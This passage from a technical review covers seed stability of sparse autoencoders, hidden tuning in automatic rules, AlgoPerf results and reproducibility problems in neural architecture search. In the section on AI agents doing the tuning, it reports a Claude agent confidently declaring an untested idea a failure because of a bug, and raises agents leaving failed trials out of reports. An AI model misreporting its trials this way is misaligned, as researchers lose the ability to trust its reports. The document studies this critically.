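The evidence on SAE types also conflicts. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than L1 SAEs, while the other two studies found the opposite. According to Brzozowski and Chung's *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), Paulo and Belrose suspect that differences in the number of dead latents explain the conflict. That would fit Song and colleagues' results, in which many rarely active latents lowered the average consistency of the L1 SAEs.

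Paulo and Belrose instead conclude from instability that an SAE is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, one of several possible ones, and not a list of the concepts the model really uses. Barez and colleagues likewise advise researchers to present SAE latents as one valid approximation. They add that when two SAE types differ less than two seeds of the same type do, the difference may have nothing to do with the type, and that few published comparisons check this. Song and colleagues reply that a decomposition is more useful if its parts are stable, and that claims about causes or safety need a measured level of stability.

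Both sides can accept the measurement but disagree about what a low score means. Song and colleagues' experiment with artificial data shows why that is hard to settle. When they gave an SAE 160 latents to represent 80 true concepts, its best 80 latents matched the true concepts with a score of 0.95, but the score between two runs was only 0.77. The spare latents varied from run to run, so a low score between runs can come from SAEs that have each found every concept.

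SAEs can also have high seed stability and be wrong. In the earlier two-concept example, only the mixed dictionary makes no error with one active latent, so every run that reaches zero error learns it. Seed stability is then 1, although no latent represents the second concept. This matters for any pipeline that selects settings by stability, as Song and colleagues propose doing for $k$. They say that stability falls when $k$ is too small as well as when it is too large. In the range that Gerasimov and colleagues tested on GPT-2, however, the smallest $k$ always gave the most stable latents.

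### Agreement from a shared starting point

Runs can also agree because they started in the same place. In *Archetypal SAE* (2025), Fel and colleagues proposed a type of SAE for vision models that was meant to be more stable. Its dictionary directions must be weighted averages of fixed reference points taken from the data:

$$D = WC$$

Each row of $C$ is a reference point found by k-means clustering. Each row of $W$ contains non-negative weights that add up to 1. A relaxed version lets every direction move a limited distance from its average. Fel and colleagues reported that this constraint made dictionaries significantly more stable.

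Brzozowski and Chung argue that the stability came from the starting point. The published method starts each latent exactly on one reference point, and every run used the same points. The dictionaries were therefore identical before training, and high similarity at the end shows only that they didn't move far apart. The ordinary SAEs in the comparison started from different random directions.

To separate the two explanations, they removed the constraint but kept the shared start. The table gives the average cosine distance between paired latents, where lower means more similar:

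| Condition | Vision model | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK, random starts | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| No constraint, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

The SAEs without the constraint agreed more closely than the archetypal ones and reconstructed activations better. In another experiment on Pythia, Brzozowski and Chung gave the archetypal SAEs different random starts. After 50 million tokens, the distance between runs had fallen from about 0.88 to 0.35, while the distance for ordinary TopK SAEs had reached 0.17. The constraint seems to have slowed convergence.

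Brzozowski and Chung found a second problem, with the use of cosine similarity. If the average activation is far from zero, all the reference points lie in roughly the same direction, so their cosine similarity is high. On Pythia, the average similarity between different reference points fell from 0.362 to 0.002 once they subtracted the mean. Fel and colleagues say in their paper that they standardised the activations, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

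The critique is convincing about the original comparison but more tentative about the method. It covers a single class of images (rabbits) and one layer of one small language model, with no search over settings. Its authors also have a competing remedy, aligned training, which improved agreement between seeds in their own tests. A shared k-means start may be enough for someone who only wants similar dictionaries from run to run, but that start is then part of the pipeline's code. A fair test would recompute the reference points with a new k-means seed and a fresh data sample for each run.

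Prescribing a seed has the same flaw to a greater degree. If a standard requires everyone to use seed 42, two teams will start and finish with identical dictionaries, whatever the quality of the SAE. Shared seeds have already caused confusion. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection had the same seed. Other researchers had used that collection to show that latents correspond across neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think this result probably depends on the shared seed.

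Paulo and Belrose, Song and colleagues, and Gerasimov and colleagues changed the starting weights and kept the order of the data fixed, while Fel and colleagues changed the order of the data and kept the starting dictionary fixed. Changing both at once would be a harder test, so the published overlap figures may be somewhat too high.

Brzozowski and Chung recommend plotting the distance between runs throughout training. If the runs start far apart and move closer together, the data must be pulling them towards a common solution. A distance that stays at zero is not evidence of this. A pipeline can easily make this plot from saved checkpoints.

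### Random models and random dictionaries

A pipeline that scores its own SAEs also needs a baseline score from SAEs trained on a model that has learned nothing about language. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, these SAEs had reconstruction and automatic interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs from trained models. A likely reason is that the text itself has structure. Even a random network gives different words different activations, so a latent can respond to a single word and receive an accurate explanation.

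Seed stability can help distinguish a trained model from a random one. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a random GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, while explanation scores could still be high. The ICML abstract of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* recommends stability as a "faithfulness filter and null check". The experiment gives good support for using it as a null check, but using it as a faithfulness filter is riskier, because stable latents can still be mixtures of concepts.

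*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports two other tests. The first used artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, some common and some very rare, with 20 active on average. Four types of SAE, all with the right width and L0, each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. Matryoshka SAEs recovered concepts best in *SynthSAEBench*, though, so rankings on artificial data depend heavily on how the data are made.

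In the second test, they trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with some of the weights held at random values. One version had a frozen decoder, so the dictionary consisted of random directions, and another had a frozen encoder. A third, the "soft-frozen" version, let each dictionary direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or more.

Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that these baselines match fully trained SAEs holds mainly for the soft-frozen version. It scored 0.88 on automatic interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained SAE, and was at least as good at editing facts in the model. The fully frozen versions' reconstructions explained only 58% to 60% of the variance in activations, against 85% for the trained SAE. These versions did surprisingly well on sparse probing, where a BatchTopK SAE with random dictionary directions matched the trained one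 at 0.70. However, its encoder could still learn, so its latents could become good detectors even though their dictionary directions were meaningless.

The soft-frozen dictionary isn't really random either. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of up to $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$ to a target at right angles to that starting point. That leaves a lot of room for learning, which probably explains why this version does so well. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising the metrics and not SAEs in general, which seems right.

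Comparing independent seeds should reveal the soft-frozen version even where the benchmark scores do not. Suppose two runs start a latent in perpendicular random directions, $r_1$ and $r_2$, and both move it as far as allowed towards the same true concept, $c$. The resulting directions, $0.8\,r_1 + 0.6\,c$ and $0.8\,r_2 + 0.6\,c$, have a similarity of only $0.6^2 = 0.36$, well below the usual threshold of 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues designed this baseline after noticing that the directions in ordinary SAEs also stay close to their starting points while the loss levels off early. If that is common in wide SAEs, it may partly explain why two seeds agree on so few latents and why longer training helps.

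## Tuning hidden inside automatic rules

Rerunning a pipeline with new seeds measures how much a result depends on chance, but it can't test whether the pipeline's constants suit only the models used to develop it, because those constants stay the same in every run.

Suppose a rule with constants $\theta$ takes a task $T$, such as one layer of one model, and returns training settings, such as a learning rate or a value of $\lambda$. The user runs it once. Its author, however, may have tried $N$ versions of the constants on $M$ development tasks and kept the version with the best average score $S$:

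$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta \in \{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N\}} \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} S(\theta, T_j)$$

The user's tuning budget $B$ includes none of the $N \times M$ runs from that search, because $\theta^*$ is now part of the code $C$.

It's easy to build such a rule by accident. To reach an L0 of about 32, Bussmann and colleagues used a $\lambda$ of 0.0018 on GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 entries, and 0.005 on Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304. If $d$ is the number of entries, the formula

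$$\lambda = 0.0000037 \times d^{\,0.93}$$

gives both values. It needs no search and looks like a scaling law, but two constants can fit any two results. Fitting the same formula to their values for an L0 of 16 gives an exponent of 1.46, and for an L0 of 64 it gives 0.20. There is little reason to expect any of these formulas to work on a third model.

Hidden tuning is harmless if the author fixed $\theta^*$ before seeing the test tasks and the rule works well on them. Later users then benefit from the development runs without repeating them. As Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues (2025), in *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?*, point out, an algorithm that people could tune once on a small problem and reuse on very different ones "might as well be hyperparameter-free". (A hyperparameter is any setting of the training procedure.)

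An automatic rule's reported advantage is misleading if the author tuned the rule's settings $\theta$ on the same tasks that appear in the results. Some of the advantage is then luck from picking the best of many runs. With 200 equally good versions, this luck adds about $2.75\sigma$ to the score on a single task, or $0.97\sigma$ to an average over eight tasks, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each score. The rest is fit, meaning that the chosen settings $\theta^*$ work better on the development tasks than elsewhere. Rerunning with fresh seeds removes the luck but not the fit, which can be detected only by testing on new tasks.

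### AlgoPerf's two rulesets

The best-developed test for this problem comes from research on optimisers, the procedures that turn a network's errors into changes to its weights. The test is AlgoPerf, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that measures how quickly a training algorithm brings various neural networks to a target score on fixed hardware. Each combination of model, dataset and target is called a workload, and the workloads range from translation to predicting the properties of molecules. Entrants may adapt only the batch size to a particular workload.

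Under the external tuning ruleset, an entrant supplies one range of settings for all workloads. In the first competition, the organisers drew five configurations from the range, counted only the fastest, repeated this with five seeds and took the median. Under the self-tuning ruleset, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, all tuning for a workload must happen "within the training time of a single run", so an entry that spends an hour trying out learning rates finishes an hour later.

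An entry's score depends on how its time compares with the fastest time on each workload. If $t_{s,w}$ is the time that entry $s$ needs on workload $w$, the benchmark computes

$$r_{s,w} = \frac{t_{s,w}}{\min_{s'} t_{s',w}}$$

and plots the share of workloads on which $r_{s,w}$ is at most $\tau$, for values of $\tau$ from 1 up to a limit. The score is the area under this curve, scaled so that an entry that is fastest everywhere gets 1. With a limit of 4, an entry that takes twice as long as the fastest gets two thirds of the credit for that workload, and one that misses the target gets none.

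*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider et al., 2025) reports the results of the first competition, which drew 18 submissions from 10 teams and took 4,270 training runs to score. Schedule-Free AdamW won the self-tuning ruleset with a score of 0.854. The organisers' baseline scored 0.819, and every other self-tuning entry scored 0.331 or less. AdamW is a standard optimiser, and people usually lower its learning rate to zero by a planned stopping point. The schedule-free version averages the weights during training, so it doesn't need a planned stopping point.

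The winner also trained about 10% faster than the external tuning baseline on the seven workloads that both completed, even though that baseline could try five configurations in parallel. Good constants can evidently help more than a small search. But the self-tuning ruleset counts only the tuning done during the run. The organisers had specially tuned their own baseline for this ruleset, and its leaderboard time did not include that work.

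To discourage entrants from fitting their constants to the known workloads, the organisers created six variants of these workloads after the code was final, for example with a different activation function or normalisation layer. An entry that failed on a variant lost its score on the original workload. Scoring without the variants would have changed the ranking only by swapping two entries. The organisers decided that the variants weren't worth the resources they required and suggested replacing them with one or two ordinary workloads. They acknowledge that the variants may have deterred overfitting, an effect that wouldn't be visible in the ranking.

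### Published defaults and recalibrated ones

*How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?* used eight AlgoPerf workloads to test optimisers that set their own learning rate. Several of them start from a result about simple (convex) problems, for which the best constant learning rate over $K$ steps is

$$\eta = \frac{R}{G\sqrt{K}}$$

where $R$ is the distance from the starting weights to the solution and $G$ is a limit on the size of the gradient. Nobody knows $R$ in advance, so Prodigy, one of these optimisers, starts from a guess of 0.000001 and raises it as evidence accumulates during training. Mechanic, another, wraps around an existing optimiser and adjusts the size of its steps.

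With their published defaults, only one of these methods reached any target, and only on one workload. The test was harsh because it left out the learning-rate schedules that several of the methods' developers recommend. Kasimbeg and colleagues then searched for better constants. For each of the most promising methods, they drew 200 configurations at each of three training horizons and looked for one that worked across all eight workloads. The horizon is the number of steps over which the learning rate falls to zero, here 33%, 50% or 66% of the maximum. They gave AdamW and NadamW, a close variant, the same number of configurations.

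| Method | Score at 33% | Score at 50% | Score at 66% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.498 | 0.242 | 0.276 |
| NadamW | 0.369 | 0.452 | 0.480 |
| Prodigy | 0.245 | 0.455 | 0.477 |
| Mechanic | 0.469 | 0.434 | 0.375 |

Prodigy and Mechanic did much better after recalibration, reaching up to five targets. But at their best horizons, they still trailed NadamW slightly and AdamW by a little more. Removing the learning rate from the search had not made the remaining constants noticeably easier to choose. The gap between the best and worst method was 0.029, while changing the horizon moved AdamW's score by up to 0.256. Some of that change may be due to which configurations the search happened to draw, but the choice of constants clearly affects performance more than the choice of method.

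Using one of these configurations takes only one run, but finding it took $200 \times 3 \times 8 = 4{,}800$ runs, not counting the final checks with five seeds. The comparison is fair because every method in the table had the same search. It doesn't show how any of them would do on a ninth workload, since the search used all eight.

Kasimbeg and colleagues also added Schedule-Free AdamW to the pool, using its times from the competition. It scored 0.860 and reached seven of the eight targets. The comparison is approximate because the hardware differed and the entrants knew the workloads when they prepared their code. Adding Schedule-Free AdamW lowered AdamW's score from 0.498 to 0.478, although AdamW's times hadn't changed, so AlgoPerf scores from different pools are not comparable.

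### The 2026 leaderboard

*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled et al., 2026) reports newer self-tuning results for 13 submissions on nine workloads, with no held-out variants. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first again, scoring 0.568, while the baseline from the first competition scored 0.451. No entry reached more than six targets. The winning code used PyTorch. A version of the same algorithm in the JAX framework scored 0.441, so changing the framework lowered the score by more than the winner's lead over the baseline.

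The second-placed entry, which scored 0.519, was nominally AdEMAMix, an optimiser that adds a slow-moving average of past gradients to the usual fast one. Its code phased in the slow average over 500,000 steps, but the workloads last only about 8,000 to 113,000, so the slow average had almost no effect and the entry was in practice a well-tuned AdamW. Another entry, which phased it in over 60% of each workload's steps, scored only 0.246 and came twelfth. Most of the difference between two versions of Muon, a newer optimiser, also came from constants. Changing only the constants raised its score from 0.314 to 0.423, while dividing its computation more efficiently between processors had added just 0.017.

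After the first competition, AlgoPerf added a workload that trains a small language model, which happens to test the old constants on a new task. The old baseline reached the target in 43% of the time allowed. The original Schedule-Free entry missed the target in PyTorch but reached it in 27% of the time allowed in JAX. If the two versions share their constants, the failure probably comes from the implementation.

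To measure how much each optimiser depends on tuning for the task at hand, Kasimbeg and colleagues tried 100 configurations of four optimisers on every workload. Let $S_w(c)$ be the speed of configuration $c$ on workload $w$, relative to the time budget. With $W$ workloads, they define retention as

$$\frac{\max_c \frac{1}{W}\sum_w S_w(c)}{\frac{1}{W}\sum_w \max_c S_w(c)}$$

The numerator uses one configuration everywhere, and the denominator uses the best one for each workload.

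| Optimiser | One configuration for all | Best for each workload | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 0.989 | 1.509 | 65.5% |
| DiLoCo | 0.786 | 1.279 | 61.4% |
| Muon | 0.927 | 1.973 | 47.0% |
| AdEMAMix | 0.583 | 1.403 | 41.5% |

Muon is fastest when tuned separately for each workload, but NAdamW is fastest when one configuration is used for all of them. The true retention may be somewhat higher than these figures, because choosing the best configuration for each workload is more subject to luck than choosing one overall.

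The search ranges also contain hidden tuning. DiLoCo's main learning rate varied only by a factor of about 3, while NAdamW's varied by a factor of 500, so whoever set DiLoCo's range had already excluded most of the bad values. With these ranges, only 1% of DiLoCo's configurations failed by the paper's criterion, compared with 70% of NAdamW's, and the paper calls DiLoCo the most robust of the four.

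### Three tests for an SAE pipeline

These results suggest that an automatic rule should be compared with a well-tuned baseline. A controller or an automatic search for L0 may beat a library's default settings but still lose to a plain TopK recipe tuned with the same number of development runs. The evidence that existing rules transfer is limited. The controller in *SynthSAEBench* kept the same constants across variations of one artificial benchmark, and the automatic L0 search needed a lot of retuning on language models.

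One way to test whether tuning affected the results is to halve and double each constant, repeat every variant with several seeds, and check whether the results change by more than they do between seeds. If they don't, the author's tuning can't have mattered much near the chosen values. The *SynthSAEBench* controller has seven constants, so this requires 14 variants. The test should also switch off the mechanism. AdEMAMix's 500,000-step constant could have passed a test that only doubled it, because the mechanism was already barely active.

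With more compute, a team can sample many configurations and see where the good ones lie. For a constant sampled between $\theta_{\min}$ and $\theta_{\max}$, Kasimbeg and colleagues compute

$$I = \frac{W_1(P_{\text{top}},\, P_{\text{all}})}{\theta_{\max}-\theta_{\min}}$$

where $P_{\text{all}}$ is the distribution of all sampled values, $P_{\text{top}}$ is the distribution of the best 10%, and $W_1$ is the average distance one would have to move values to turn the first distribution into the second. If the best values are spread evenly over the range, $I$ is 0. If they all sit at one end, it is 0.5. The learning rate was consistently among the two most important settings, and the best ranges for different workloads sometimes barely overlapped. A pipeline that automates $\lambda$ but fixes the learning rate may therefore have left the more sensitive choice to its author.

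Another test is to hold out whole models or layers. Held-out text from the development layer won't do, because the constants may suit that layer's activations. Neighbouring layers are a weak test too, since their activations are similar. The author should freeze $\theta^*$, run the pipeline on a new model and only then search for better constants there. The loss from not tuning on a new task $T$ is

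$$\max_{\theta} S(\theta, T) - S(\theta^*, T)$$

A small loss on several unrelated models would be good evidence that the rule is automatic in a useful sense.

Probe researchers can hold out kinds of data as well. Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds of their Gemini probes on validation data whose ordinary traffic contained no coding prompts, then tested the probes on data whose ordinary traffic was all coding prompts. They also found that, out of 100 seeds, the one that scored best on the test data often did much better there than the one chosen using validation data. A team that chose seeds by test score would have reported the higher score, which its pipeline could not reproduce on new data.

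The remaining test is to disclose the development runs: how many there were, on which models, and what happened in the ones that failed. If $U$ later tasks use the rule, the full cost per task is

$$B + \frac{N \times M}{U}$$

The 4,800 runs for the recalibrated optimisers come to 600 per workload if people use the result only on the original eight, but fewer than five if they also apply it to a thousand new tasks. Code can record these runs automatically and more reliably than an author can remember them, but a log can still miss tuning inherited from earlier work. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, about a coding contest, describes an entry that combined improvements from earlier entries, so its own log would have left out most of the search. OpenAI independently reproduced every record-setting entry, which confirms the scores but doesn't show how many attempts came before them.

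Training small SAEs for such tests need not cost much. Karvonen put the price of training six SAEs on Gemma-2-2B at about $1.20. At that rate, trying 200 versions of the constants on eight layers would cost roughly $320. But in the post *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (2026), Chanin estimates that properly evaluating a single change with SAEBench can easily cost over $1,000 because the metrics are so noisy.

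### When an AI agent does the tuning

That post describes a pipeline that an AI agent developed. Chanin told Claude Opus 4.6 to improve SAEs on *SynthSAEBench* and left it running overnight. In each round, the agent picked an idea, wrote the code, trained an SAE and wrote a report. Training took about 20 minutes, so a single GPU could train around 30 SAEs in ten hours. By morning, the F1 score had risen from 0.88 to 0.95. After another day it reached 0.97, the same as the benchmark's supervised probes, and the average match between latents and true directions (MCC) had risen from 0.78 to 0.84.

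Some of the gains came from options already in Chanin's code, such as starting with a large $k$ and lowering it during training. Others came from a new encoder that the agent devised after finding a 2010 paper on an older dictionary learning method. The encoder computes the latents, then uses the reconstruction error to correct them. With more than about three of these correction steps, the SAEs explained more variance but tracked the true concepts less well, so an agent maximising reconstruction would have kept adding steps.

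All the agent's trials count towards the tuning budget, even though a program chose them. Chanin also intervened by editing the list of ideas between rounds. The post says that many ideas failed but doesn't list them, so readers can't tell how many trials produced the final recipe.

The improvement is too large to be seed noise, which was barely visible on this benchmark. Overfitting is a more serious concern, since the agent developed and scored everything on one artificial model. Chanin suspects that the agent over-optimised for that model and plans to build a set of different ones. Early tests on language models give some support to this suspicion. The new encoder seems to break at the correction strength that worked on artificial data, and at lower strengths Chanin can't distinguish its effect from noise.

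A commenter had given the same task to another group of Claude agents and reached an F1 of 0.989 with a different method, which drops active latents that contribute too little to the reconstruction. The agents therefore didn't settle on a single recipe, even with the same benchmark and a clear score. Another commenter, who had worked on the Gemini probes, suspected that much of the reported progress from automated research is noise, because agents can try far more ideas than people. The commenter cited a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which an agent's last improvement to language-model training was a new random seed. Chanin agreed that noise was likely but thought the method worthwhile if even a tenth of the results were real insights. Accepting that much noise is reasonable when looking for ideas, but not when reporting a score.

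Agents can also misreport their own trials. In one round, a bug kept the code from testing the idea, but Claude confidently concluded that the idea didn't work. It found the mistake only after Chanin told it to check. A log of just the agent's conclusions would have shown the idea as tested and failed, so a useful log has to include the code and raw output. Nobody seems to have measured how often agents leave failed trials out of reports on SAEs or probes.

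Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, found similar misreadings in a more controlled setting. Their agents searched an existing SAE with 131,072 latents for the latent that best represented a given concept, such as Portuguese text. The agents wrote their own test sentences and could measure which latents responded, but they never saw the evaluation data, so they couldn't tune to the final score. Over 20 concepts, the best agent, Kimi K3, scored 65.8, compared with 85.6 for latents chosen by experts. Agents were nearly as good as experts at finding latents that respond only to the right concept (92.9 against 98.9) but much worse at finding ones that steer the model's output towards it (at best 31.5 against 57.8).

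Even this benchmark set steering strength differently for the agents' and experts' latents. It calibrated the strength for the agents' latents on five extra prompts, to keep the output from degenerating, but used a fixed reference strength for the experts' latents. Some of the steering gap may come from this difference.

Tan and colleagues ran every agent three times on each concept. The standard deviation of the overall score was 0.4 points for Claude Opus 5 and 7.4 for GPT-5.6 Luna, and the top three agents were within a point of each other. An agent inside a training pipeline would add this kind of variation to the variation from the SAE's random seed. To measure this added variation, a team would have to rerun the agent's entire search, because retraining the SAE that the agent chose repeats only the last step.

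## What the reproducibility dispute in AutoML showed

Researchers in automatic machine learning (AutoML) ran into many of these problems before interpretability researchers did. AutoML replaces an expert's choice of model, features and settings with a search. *Gradient-Descent Steps to Success over Mean Accuracy* (2026) credits it with improving on the best human-tuned pipelines and making machine learning accessible to non-experts. One branch, neural architecture search (NAS), searches for the best network layout. Its developers define a search space of allowed architectures, a method for picking candidates, and a way to score them. Some early searches used 2,000 or more GPU-days (a GPU-day is one GPU running for one day). By 2019 NAS papers were reporting steady gains, but several groups doubted that the searches were responsible.

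### Random search as a baseline

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, compared NAS methods with random search, which picks architectures at random and keeps the best one. Earlier papers had made this baseline easy to beat by sampling few architectures. Of two leading methods, ENAS had been compared with a single random architecture, and DARTS with the best of 8 on one benchmark and 24 on the other.

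Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much compute as DARTS and stopped training poor candidates early. They trained every architecture for one pass through the data, then gave the best quarter four times as much training, and repeated this step up to a maximum of 300 passes. They tried over 300 architectures on Penn Treebank, a language-modelling benchmark, and over 700 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They also combined random search with weight sharing, a technique from ENAS and DARTS in which all architectures share one set of weights, so the search doesn't have to train each from scratch.

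| Method | Penn Treebank, perplexity | CIFAR-10, test error |
|---|---|---|
| Random search, as reported by the DARTS developers | 59.4 | 3.29% |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% (best seed 2.85%) |
| Random search with weight sharing | 55.5 | 2.85% |
| ENAS, published | 56.3 | 2.89% (best result only) |
| DARTS, published | 55.7 | 2.76% |

Lower is better in both columns. Random search with early stopping roughly matched ENAS, although on CIFAR-10 it beat ENAS only when Li and Talwalkar compared best results. With weight sharing, random search beat every earlier NAS result on Penn Treebank and came close to DARTS on CIFAR-10.

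Random search with weight sharing also needed some tuning. Li and Talwalkar tried four versions of it on Penn Treebank and five on CIFAR-10, where they describe ranking candidate architectures on the test set. The results also varied between runs. On Penn Treebank, perplexity rose from 55.5 to 56.5 with new seeds, which is worse than the simpler random search. On CIFAR-10, the error of 2.85% was the lowest of six runs, which averaged 2.92%.

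Li and Talwalkar checked 12 neural architecture search (NAS) papers published at three leading conferences since 2018 and found that none was exactly reproducible. Six came with code for both the search and the final training, one with code for the final training only, and five with neither. None gave the random seeds. Li and Talwalkar couldn't reproduce the ENAS perplexity of 56.3 even with the published architecture and code.

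### What the training recipe contributed

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, measured how much of the reported accuracy came from the search. They took eight NAS methods and five image datasets. For each combination, they ran the search eight times and also drew eight random architectures from the same search space. They trained both groups with the method's own recipe and calculated the relative improvement:

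$$RI = 100 \times \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{search}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{random}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{random}}}$$

The searched and random architectures share the same search space and training recipe, so $RI$ reflects only the search. It was negative in 13 of the 40 combinations of method and dataset, where the searched architectures did worse than the average random one. Only one method had a positive $RI$ on all five datasets.

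The largest gain from searching for an architecture on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 percentage points. Changing the training recipe, for example by training longer or altering the images more, raised accuracy by over 3 points. With the best recipe, one of eight random architectures reached 98.15%, only 0.25 points below the best published result.

The search spaces also left search methods little room to improve accuracy. Yang and colleagues trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS space, and all of them reached between 96.18% and 97.56% accuracy. Deliberately filling the space with worse operations lowered accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points. With differences this small, an architecture's rank depends heavily on the seed. The rankings of 32 architectures under two seeds had a Kendall correlation of 0.48, so about a quarter of all pairs changed order.

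Human expertise had therefore moved from the architecture to the search space, the training recipe and the search methods' own settings. The methods' developers had mostly tuned these settings on CIFAR-10, and Yang and colleagues found that none had reported how long the tuning took.

### The checklist and its aftermath

In response, Lindauer and Hutter (2019) made 14 recommendations in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* and turned them into a checklist for authors and reviewers. The recommendations include publishing the code for both the search and the training recipe, comparing against random baselines, repeating runs with several seeds and reporting performance as a function of compute.

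Lindauer and Hutter say they have often heard that a NAS method doesn't work on a new dataset until someone tunes its settings. They think this "should ring an alarm bell", because people are then tuning the search by hand instead of the architecture. They recommend that authors report how they chose these settings and count the tuning needed for a new dataset as part of the method's running time.

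They also want the full cost of a search. If a team runs $k$ searches and then tests the $k$ resulting architectures to choose one, it should report

$$k \cdot (T_{\text{search}} + T_{\text{valid}})$$

When Li and Talwalkar reran DARTS on CIFAR-10, four searches took 4 GPU-days and choosing among their results took another 6. Counting only one search would have given a total of 1 GPU-day instead of 10.

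The checklist also recommends using benchmarks that allow fair comparisons with much less computation. For one of these, NAS-Bench-101, a team trained all 423,000 architectures in a small search space and published the scores, so others could test a search method by looking up results in a table. A survey of a thousand papers, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), still describes the same problems as holding back the field. It recommends tuning a method on one dataset and then freezing its settings for all the others, because good settings often don't transfer.

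### Opposite conclusions from different search spaces

A fair procedure can still give the wrong impression if someone chooses its search space badly. Suppose two training methods reach these accuracies:

| Learning rate | Method J | Method K |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 88% | 92% |
| 0.01 | 91% | 89% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 70% |

When the search covers 0.01 and 0.1, method J beats method K by 91% to 89%. When it covers 0.001 and 0.01, K beats J by 92% to 91%. In each search, both methods get the same values and the same number of attempts.

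Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* that the choice of hyperparameter search can change the result of a comparison between optimisers. They repeated a well-known experiment in which Adam did worse than simpler optimisers at training an image classifier. That experiment searched over learning rates but left Adam's other settings at their defaults. When they also tuned $\epsilon$, a small constant that keeps Adam from dividing by zero, all the optimisers performed about equally well. They point out that significance tests don't prevent this problem, because the tests measure the noise within a search and not the effect of choosing a different one.

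To define a trustworthy conclusion, they imagine a demon who can run searches with any search space and seed, then show us only some of the results. A procedure is safe if, within a given amount of computing time, the demon could not lead us to one conclusion when other runs would have led us to the opposite one. They prove that a modified version of random search meets this condition. The guarantee covers only consistency, so a conclusion can pass and still be false.

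Every run the demon shows us can be reproduced exactly from its recorded code, settings and seed. Publishing a pipeline's code therefore doesn't protect against this problem, and requiring everyone to use the same search space would only hide it. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), which develops the same argument, concludes that no single defence suits every task and that researchers should explain how they chose the settings of the search itself.

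### Reporting the score at every budget

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that researchers stop reporting only the best score from a search. Their alternative is a curve showing the best score one should expect from $n$ random trials, for each $n$ up to the number actually run. If $\hat P(V \le v)$ is the share of trials that scored $v$ or less, the estimate is

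$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v\,\big(\hat P(V \le v)^n - \hat P(V < v)^n\big)$$

The part in brackets is the chance that the best of $n$ trials scores exactly $v$. The researcher can compute the curve from trials they have already run.

Suppose three trials of method A score 0.70, 0.72 and 0.74, and three trials of method B score 0.50, 0.70 and 0.80. With $n = 1$, the formula gives the averages, 0.72 for A and 0.67 for B. With $n = 2$, it weights the lowest, middle and highest scores by 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, giving 0.729 for A and 0.733 for B. Someone who can run only one trial should use A, and someone who can run more should use B. A table of best scores would show only that B's best score is 0.06 higher.

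Dodge and colleagues found the same pattern when classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Simple logistic regression did better than a neural network for budgets of up to about 10 trials, and the neural network did better beyond that. They also checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, and none reported everything they recommend.

*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) analyses a flaw in the formula, which tends to underestimate the expected best score because it can count the same trial twice. In the example, averaging over all pairs of different trials instead gives 0.733 for A and 0.767 for B, which makes B's lead much larger. The formula also requires independent trials, so it doesn't apply when a person or an AI agent chooses each trial after seeing the last. Measuring how the results of such a search depend on its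 budget requires repeating the whole search.

*Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (Teja S, Mai and colleagues, 2019) applied this approach to optimisers on nine tasks. It defines an optimiser as an update rule and a probability distribution over its settings, so a method without guidance on its settings is incomplete. Adam with only its learning rate tuned was the most likely to give the best result at every budget. Tuning all of Adam's settings was worse with few trials but came within 2 to 3% with many. A similar curve for SAEs would test whether TopK is the better choice on a small budget and JumpReLU on a large one.

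The distributions reintroduce the hidden tuning that AlgoPerf is meant to control. Teja S and colleagues ran a wide search on the benchmark tasks, kept every configuration within 20% of the best result, and fitted the distributions to those. They left this step out when counting tuning compute because others can reuse the distributions. The 20% cutoff is a human choice, although they describe their protocol as free of arbitrary human choices that would bias the results.

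### When a longer search makes the result worse

More tuning can also do harm. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, studied searches that keep finding better validation scores while test performance gets worse. Let $\lambda_t^*$ be the configuration with the lowest validation error after $t$ trials. They define overtuning as

$$\text{ot}_t = \text{test}(\lambda_t^*) - \min_{t' \le t} \text{test}(\lambda_{t'}^*)$$

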